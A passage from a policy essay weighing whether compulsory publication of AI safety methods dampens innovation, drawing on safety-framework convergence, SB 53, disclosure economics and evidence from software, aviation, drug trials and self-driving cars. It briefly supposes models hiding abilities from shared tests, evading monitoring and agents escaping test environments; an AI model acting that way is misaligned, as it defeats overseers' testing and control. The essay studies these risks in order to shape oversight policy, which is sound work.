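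All three groups in the contest would eventually see each other's code, so the experiment compares early with late disclosure and offers no evidence about methods that would otherwise stay secret permanently. A duty to publish only finished methods would be closer to the conditions in the closed group, where people explored widely and worked hard before anyone could copy them.

### How safety frameworks became alike

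AI companies have been reading each other's safety frameworks for three years. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. In May 2024, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). They included the leading American developers as well as Naver in South Korea, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Cohere in Canada.

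| What the framework contains | Companies, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for released models | 12 |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 |
| A plan for updating the framework | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds that trigger more protection | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| When or how often to test models | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
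| Tests that try to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |

The companies also worry about many of the same risks. Eleven of the twelve frameworks cover biological or chemical weapons, and several base their threshold on how much a model would help someone with only basic training. Six cover the risk that AI could automate AI research. Only Google DeepMind's and NVIDIA's list manipulation of people as a separate danger.

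Companies had reasons to produce similar documents even without copying each other. METR had suggested an outline, governments had asked for specific commitments, and companies facing the same dangers might have reached some of the same conclusions independently. The similarity therefore doesn't prove that publication makes companies copy each other.

The similarities are also mostly in structure. NVIDIA and Cohere concentrate on risks in particular uses of AI, while xAI and Magic rely more than the others on numerical test scores. Two companies can promise to add safeguards at a certain threshold and then build completely different ones. The frameworks therefore show that a way of organizing safety work can spread across an industry within about two years, but not that companies have stopped looking for new methods.

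### Whether the law pushes towards sameness

California's SB 53 could strengthen the tendency toward shared methods. It requires a large developer's framework to cover ten subjects, including how the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". A company could still explain that it had found a better method. But if an accident leads to an investigation, common practice is easier to defend than an unusual method.

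SB 53 also requires developers to describe how they define and assess capability thresholds, and the EU Code requires signatories to set measurable tiers of risk. Companies had been using thresholds voluntarily for two years before the California law passed. If someone invents a better way to decide when a model needs more protection, developers can adopt it, but they will still have to write about thresholds. This is a mild form of lock-in, in which an early choice survives because it has become difficult to change.

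How much harm this does depends partly on who decides what counts as best practice. The citation studies are somewhat reassuring, since standards bodies mostly picked technologies that other inventors already found valuable. But a committee choosing safeguards against rare catastrophes would have much less evidence, because a safeguard could fail without anyone noticing for years, while users soon notice when a network protocol works badly. The committee's members might also agree on whatever was cheapest, or on a method one of them already used.

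Shared methods mainly help by raising the minimum standard of safety work and making models easier to compare. A company with a small safety team can follow a good common practice instead of inventing a poor one. If every developer runs the same test for dangerous biology knowledge, a regulator can compare their models, which is nearly impossible when each company designs its own test and reports the result in its own way.

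Varied safeguards are less likely than identical ones to all fail together, but whether that makes them safer depends on how many failures it takes to cause a disaster. Suppose each of five developers has a safeguard with a 10% chance of containing a serious hole. If the safeguards are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one has a hole and a one in 100,000 chance that all five do. If all five developers use the same safeguard, both chances are 10%.

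Someone trying to make a biological weapon needs only one vulnerable model, so the shared safeguard protects better against that danger even though it is no stronger than the others. It would protect better still if the developers had chosen the best of the five. The advantage would shrink if attackers put all their effort into breaking it. Variety helps more when people need at least one model they can still trust, for example to repair software after attackers have taken over the rest.

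Variety is also more useful than uniformity in testing, because different tests are less likely to miss the same problem, and one company's discovery can warn the others. If every company used the same test, a model that recognized it and hid an ability at one company could probably do the same at the others.

Regulators could get most of the benefit of comparing developers from a small set of common tests, and ask each developer to add some of its own. Companies that wanted to save money would drop the additional tests first, since a developer that had passed the common ones would gain little legal protection from designing more. Lawmakers who wanted variety would have to require it explicitly or pay outside researchers to design different tests.

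## Compulsory safety disclosure in other industries

Patents and technical standards describe technology that companies hope to profit from. Safety disclosures mostly cover failures, such as a crash or a drug that didn't work, rather than methods for preventing them. Companies have reason to hide failures because the news can put customers off, and to hide methods because publishing them can help a rival.

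### How a duty to disclose can discourage testing

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) uses a model to show how a duty to disclose known risks can leave companies knowing less about their products, since a company can't disclose a danger it never looked for. Each company in the model can pay for a test that reveals how dangerous its product is. Customers bear any harm themselves, so they buy less of a product they think is dangerous. Without a test result, they know only how dangerous such products are on average.

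If disclosure is voluntary, companies publish good results and withhold bad ones. Customers are suspicious of silence, but they can't tell whether a silent company is hiding something or never ran the test. A company with bad results therefore looks only somewhat worse than average. Under a duty to disclose, it would have to reveal how dangerous its product is.

Suppose a product is equally likely to cause harm of 0 or 8. With the straight-line demand curve from Polinsky and Shavell's appendix, a company might earn 100 if customers know the harm is 0, 64 if they expect the average of 4, and 36 if they know it is 8. Under mandatory disclosure, a company that tests earns 68 on average, only 4 more than it earns without testing, so it will pay no more than 4 for the test.

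Now suppose disclosure is voluntary and 40 out of 100 companies test. Half of them get bad results and stay silent, as do the 60 that never tested, so customers expect a harm of 5 from a silent company, which earns 56. A company that tests has an even chance of earning 100 or 56, an average of 78. Because it can withhold a bad result, it will pay up to 22 for the test, the difference between 78 and the 56 it would earn without testing.

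Mandatory disclosure reveals bad test results that companies would have hidden, but fewer companies have results to report because they test less. Polinsky and Shavell find that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, depending on how much customers gain from the extra good results disclosed under the voluntary rule and how much the extra tests cost.

Strict liability, which makes a company pay for any harm its product causes, removes the difference between the two rules. Customers expect full compensation, so a bad test result doesn't put them off and the company loses nothing by publishing it. The company still has a reason to test, because it can use the result to estimate how much compensation it will owe and to set its price. A negligence rule, under which only careless companies pay, doesn't remove the difference. Companies take enough care to avoid paying,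 so customers still bear the harm and react to bad test results.

Compulsory testing could also solve the problem. If regulators could perfectly control what companies test, companies couldn't choose to stay ignorant, and a duty to disclose would do no damage. But regulators don't know everything worth testing. For example, US rules make bicycle manufacturers test brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one.

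Strict liability would work less well for catastrophic AI risks, because the damage could exceed everything a developer owns and many of the victims wouldn't be its customers. Compulsory testing looks more promising, although a developer could run the required tests and avoid looking for other dangers.

Neither remedy would protect the reward for inventing a safety method, because a developer whose rival copies its filter loses the same advantage however the law treats accidents. Polinsky and Shavell also assume that every company makes a different product, so their model leaves out rivals' use of the disclosed information, and evidence on that has to come from real industries.

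### Who discloses what in four industries

| Industry | Who discloses | To whom and when | Failure or method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | People who find a security flaw in someone else's product | The vendor first, then the public, often after a deadline | Failure, sometimes with a method of attack |
| Aviation | Pilots, air traffic controllers and other staff, voluntarily | NASA, in confidence; the public sees anonymous versions | Failure |
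| Clinical trials | The company or institution that runs the trial | A public registry, generally within a year of completion | Successes and failures, with the method of the test |
| Self-driving cars in California | The company testing the car | The state, within ten days of a collision; the state publishes the reports | Failure |

### Software flaws and publication deadlines

Security researchers who report a flaw privately often give the vendor a deadline, after which they publish it. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes such reports to vendors, adopted a 45-day deadline in 2000. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. Disclosure is effectively compulsory for vendors because they can't stop publication, even though no law sets these deadlines.

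Software vendors seem to release patches sooner when vulnerabilities are disclosed. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) combined data from CERT and the security website SecurityFocus, and found that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to issue a patch. Because the study is about timing, this figure probably describes the chance that a vendor issues a patch on any given day, rather than the share of vendors that ever do. Immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days.

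Private communication may have helped too. Vendors fixed flaws faster when CERT had handled them, which Arora and colleagues suggest may reflect CERT's close contact with vendors and the value of its analysis.

The result depends on adjusting for differences between flaws. A plot of the data without such adjustments, on the blog The Shape of Code (2016), appeared to contradict the popular belief that publicity speeds up fixes. For example, flaws that become public immediately may be harder to fix than privately reported ones, which would hide any benefit from publicity.

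A fix also protects nobody until users install it. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* describes research in which attackers exploited flaws faster than defenders patched them in about nine of 15 months. Either side could gain the advantage depending on when exploit code, which shows how to use a flaw, was released. Publishing an attack method can therefore be much riskier than announcing that a flaw exists.

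Arora and colleagues measured how quickly vendors repaired their own products, not whether other companies did more or less security research. Their findings suggest that a disclosure deadline could make an AI developer repair a known weakness in its safeguards sooner, because it wouldn't want the weakness to become public first. A deadline for publishing a safety method wouldn't create the same pressure, since the developer has nothing to repair and might gain by finishing the work later.

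### Confidential reporting in aviation

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which cannot punish them, took over collecting the reports in 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can now describe errors and near misses to NASA in confidence.

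When people report safety problems to NASA, the FAA generally can't use the reports to punish anyone, though this protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns about a violation another way, it can waive the penalty when the violation was unintentional, the person reported it to NASA within ten days, and other conditions are met. NASA removes identifying details before adding reports to a public database. It also publishes a safety newsletter and sends alerts about urgent hazards.

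*My Precious Crash Data* (Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) cites aviation as an industry where competitors have learned from each other's incidents. It attributes this to non-punitive reporting, standard formats and clear rules about who manages the information.

But the number of reports isn't a good measure of how much safer flying has become, because it rises both when people become more willing to report and when more goes wrong. The American system also opened to the whole country at once, so there is no obvious group of airlines to compare against. Fatal accidents became much rarer over the following decades, but better aircraft, navigation and training contributed too. We also can't tell from the reports whether airlines did less safety research of their own because they could learn from others.

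Free-riding seems unlikely to be a serious problem with this kind of information, because no one has to spend money to discover it. A pilot who reads about another pilot's mistake on a confusing approach can avoid repeating it. Airlines also use many of the same aircraft and airports, so a warning from one is often directly useful to another.

AI developers could exchange anonymous warnings, as pilots do, but their anonymity would be harder to protect. Thousands of pilots might have made a particular mistake, whereas readers of a report about AI agents attacking a company like Hugging Face would quickly work out whose agents they were.

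### Clinical trials and the reporting of failures

Drug companies test new medicines on people in three main phases. They mainly check safety in a small group in Phase 1, look for evidence that the drug works in Phase 2, and try to confirm this in up to 3,000 people in Phase 3. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relies on these trials to decide whether to approve a drug, so companies can't stay ignorant as easily as those in Polinsky and Shavell's model. For a long time, though, they could keep quiet about bad results.

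The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 required companies to post summary trial results on the public website ClinicalTrials.gov. The law allowed fines of $10,000 a day, but according to HEC Paris' *Why Pharma Firms Withhold Trial Results Despite Regulation*, the authorities imposed none in the first seven years, so compliance was effectively voluntary. A second HEC Paris article, *What Influences Pharmaceutical Companies to Disclose Clinical Trial Results... Or Not?*, cites a 2015 estimate by Anderson and colleagues that as many as 83% of results didn't become public within a year of a trial's end.

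Medical journals had more success with registration, which makes a trial's existence public before anyone knows the result. In 2005, leading journals began requiring researchers to register a trial at its start if they wanted to publish it later. New registrations rose from 30 a week before the policy to 220 a week in 2006 and 2007, according to *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development* (Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues, 2025).

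In *Do Firms Respond to Peer Disclosures?*, Capkun, Lou and colleagues found that companies were less likely to publish their own trial results when more results from closely related trials were available. Rotterdam School of Management (2025) describes research in which competitive pressure led some companies to publish sooner than rivals or edit their research objectives after the trial had ended. Changing the objectives can make a disappointing trial look more successful, so prompt reporting doesn't guarantee an accurate account.

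### Whether rivals did less research

*Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation* (Hsu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) studied company drug projects between 2002 and 2012. After the 2007 law, companies became about 5% more likely to suspend a project and started fewer new ones.

Hsu and colleagues used the earlier journal policy to separate the law's effect from other changes. Academics had good reason to register their trials so that they could publish them, so companies working on diseases with many academic trials could already learn a lot from others. The 2007 law made a bigger difference where companies ran most trials, and suspensions rose more there.

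Hsu and colleagues argue that companies were learning from rivals' failures. Before the law, a company was less likely to suspend a project when rivals suspended theirs, perhaps because it saw a chance to get ahead, but after the law it became more likely to suspend its own. The effect was stronger for companies short of money, which have more reason to avoid an expensive failure.

One problem with this explanation is that the 2007 law didn't require results from trials of drugs the FDA never approved, as Cunningham and colleagues point out. This exemption covered many of the failures rivals could have learned most from. Some companies may have published those results anyway, but the weak enforcement makes it harder to credit the law with a large change.

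Hsu and colleagues found that serious adverse events became less frequent for the companies more affected by the law and that these companies invested more efficiently, so less research didn't necessarily mean worse medicine. They estimate that more projects could have reduced the years of healthy life lost to disease by about 8% in disease areas where the number of projects had grown slowly. In areas where adverse events had grown slowly, they credit better drugs with a reduction of about 9%. These estimates cover different groups of diseases, so the difference between them isn't the law's overall effect.

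A stricter FDA rule that took effect in 2017 provides clearer evidence. It covered trials of unapproved drugs, clarified the one-year deadline for posting results, and required companies to submit full trial protocols. Cunningham and colleagues compared company trials from before and after the change.

| | Before 2017 | From 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Successful Phase 2 trials with public results within two years | 85% | 92% |
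| Unsuccessful Phase 2 trials with public results within two years | 60% | 75% |
| Median length of a Phase 2 trial | About 700 days | About 900 days |
| Phase 1 trials followed by another trial of the same drug within a year | Nearly 70% | Under 50% |
| Active test sites two years into a Phase 2 cancer trial | About 8 | Fewer than 4 |

The rule led companies to report more results, especially failures, but the companies also slowed down. Cunningham and colleagues think the companies were waiting to learn from each other. After 2017, companies were less likely to start a Phase 2 trial when many related trials had finished but not yet reported. They didn't hesitate in this way before the rule, when they had less reason to expect those results to appear.

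Companies were more likely to start a Phase 2 trial when more drugs that worked in a similar way had succeeded in Phase 2, and less likely when more had failed. The pattern reversed for drugs in the same therapeutic class, where a rival's failure could leave a gap in the market.

The slowdown could have other causes, such as rising costs. The pandemic disrupted many trials that began in 2018 and 2019, which may explain part of why they took longer. But the drop in follow-up trials began before the pandemic, and trials without company sponsors slowed down much less, even though the share reporting within two years rose from about 20% to 60%. That difference is consistent with companies waiting for strategic reasons rather than struggling with paperwork.

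This is some of the strongest evidence for the second premise of the objection to mandatory publication, that readers do less research of their own. It contrasts with the rise in R&D after AIPA, perhaps because a company can learn from a rival's trial result whether its own experiment is worth running. An AI developer planning an expensive test of a new way to remove deceptive behavior might also wait if a rival was about to report on something similar.

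AI developers could have even more reason than drug companies to wait for a rival to find a successful method. A drug company that learns of a rival's success usually can't sell the same drug, because of patents and at least five years of exclusive rights after approval. If AI developers had to publish their safety methods, they could use each other's immediately.

### Self-driving cars and the value of crash data

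California makes companies that test self-driving cars report collisions to its Department of Motor Vehicles. Sandhaus and colleagues say that these reports leave out much of what engineers need, such as detailed data on how the vehicles moved, and that companies rarely share more than the rules require.

To find out why, Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed twelve people from twelve organizations in 2023. All of them saw benefits in sharing. One called it wasteful for so many cars to drive around the San Francisco Bay Area collecting the same data. The interviewees also thought companies could overcome privacy and technical problems, for example by blurring faces.

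The main obstacle was that the data revealed how a company approached safety, partly through which crashes it chose and how it labelled them. One participant's team had learned to search its recordings for a person lying on the ground, which could mean a car had hit a cyclist or motorcyclist. A rival that saw how the team had organized its data might learn this technique. Participants also worried about exposing the design of their machine-learning systems and the situations in which their cars were most likely to fail.

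None of the participants reported using outside data on crashes and near misses to design vehicles. Companies therefore aren't free-riding much on each other's crash data, but they aren't learning much from it either. Academic researchers, who can't get the companies' data, often simulate crashes or reconstruct them from police reports.

Sandhaus and colleagues' interviews with twelve people suggest that companies may treat safety knowledge as a competitive asset even when everyone agrees that sharing it would prevent accidents. The interviews can't show whether companies would do less safety work if they had to share more, because they only record what the interviewees believed. The researchers also found those people through their own professional networks.

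Sandhaus and colleagues propose separating safety knowledge that should be public from knowledge that companies can keep private. After an accident, companies might have to give regulators or competitors the data needed to prevent a similar one. They could also add dangerous road situations to a shared simulator without revealing the models that handle those situations. Universities could act as intermediaries, and incentive programs could help cover the cost of preparing the data.

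An AI developer could similarly share a situation in which its model tried to evade monitoring, without disclosing the technique that caught it. Rivals could then test their own models in the same situation. They would learn about the danger but still have to find their own solution, so the developer would keep more of the reward for inventing its technique.

Companies sometimes give away solutions. Sandhaus and colleagues mention Volvo, which let other car makers use the seat belt its engineer Nils Bohlin had patented, reportedly saving millions of lives. But Volvo chose to do this, and competitors could see how the belt worked by looking at one. A developer that has to publish a secret training technique gives up much more than Volvo did.

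### Full, delayed or confidential disclosure

Confidential reporting works well for failures because a warning can be useful without much technical detail. If a developer learns that another company's agents escaped from a test environment through a particular weakness, it can check its own systems the same day. California collects incident reports, and New York and Illinois have passed laws that will require them. A state could pass on anonymized warnings much as NASA does. Members of the Frontier Model Forum can share some of this information privately, but outside researchers would benefit more from public warnings.

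A method is different because nobody else can use it if only a regulator sees the details. Publishing it immediately helps the most people but gives the inventor no head start. A delay preserves some of the inventor's lead, but the drug trials suggest that a predictable publication date can also give rivals a reason to wait. A longer delay would make waiting less attractive, though the method might be out of date by the time it was published.

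The short public list of safety projects suggested by the patent evidence could have a similar drawback, because it would show developers which results might be worth waiting for. Leaving out expected completion dates would make it harder for developers to plan such a wait.

Waiting could also do more harm in AI than in medicine. A drug company that postpones a trial usually postpones its own sales, because it needs the results for approval. An AI developer that postpones safety research can often keep selling its models, and people use them without the safeguards that research might have produced. Developers would have less reason to wait if they couldn't release a model until it had adequate safeguards. Some developers already make promises like this in their safety frameworks, and California can enforce those promises.
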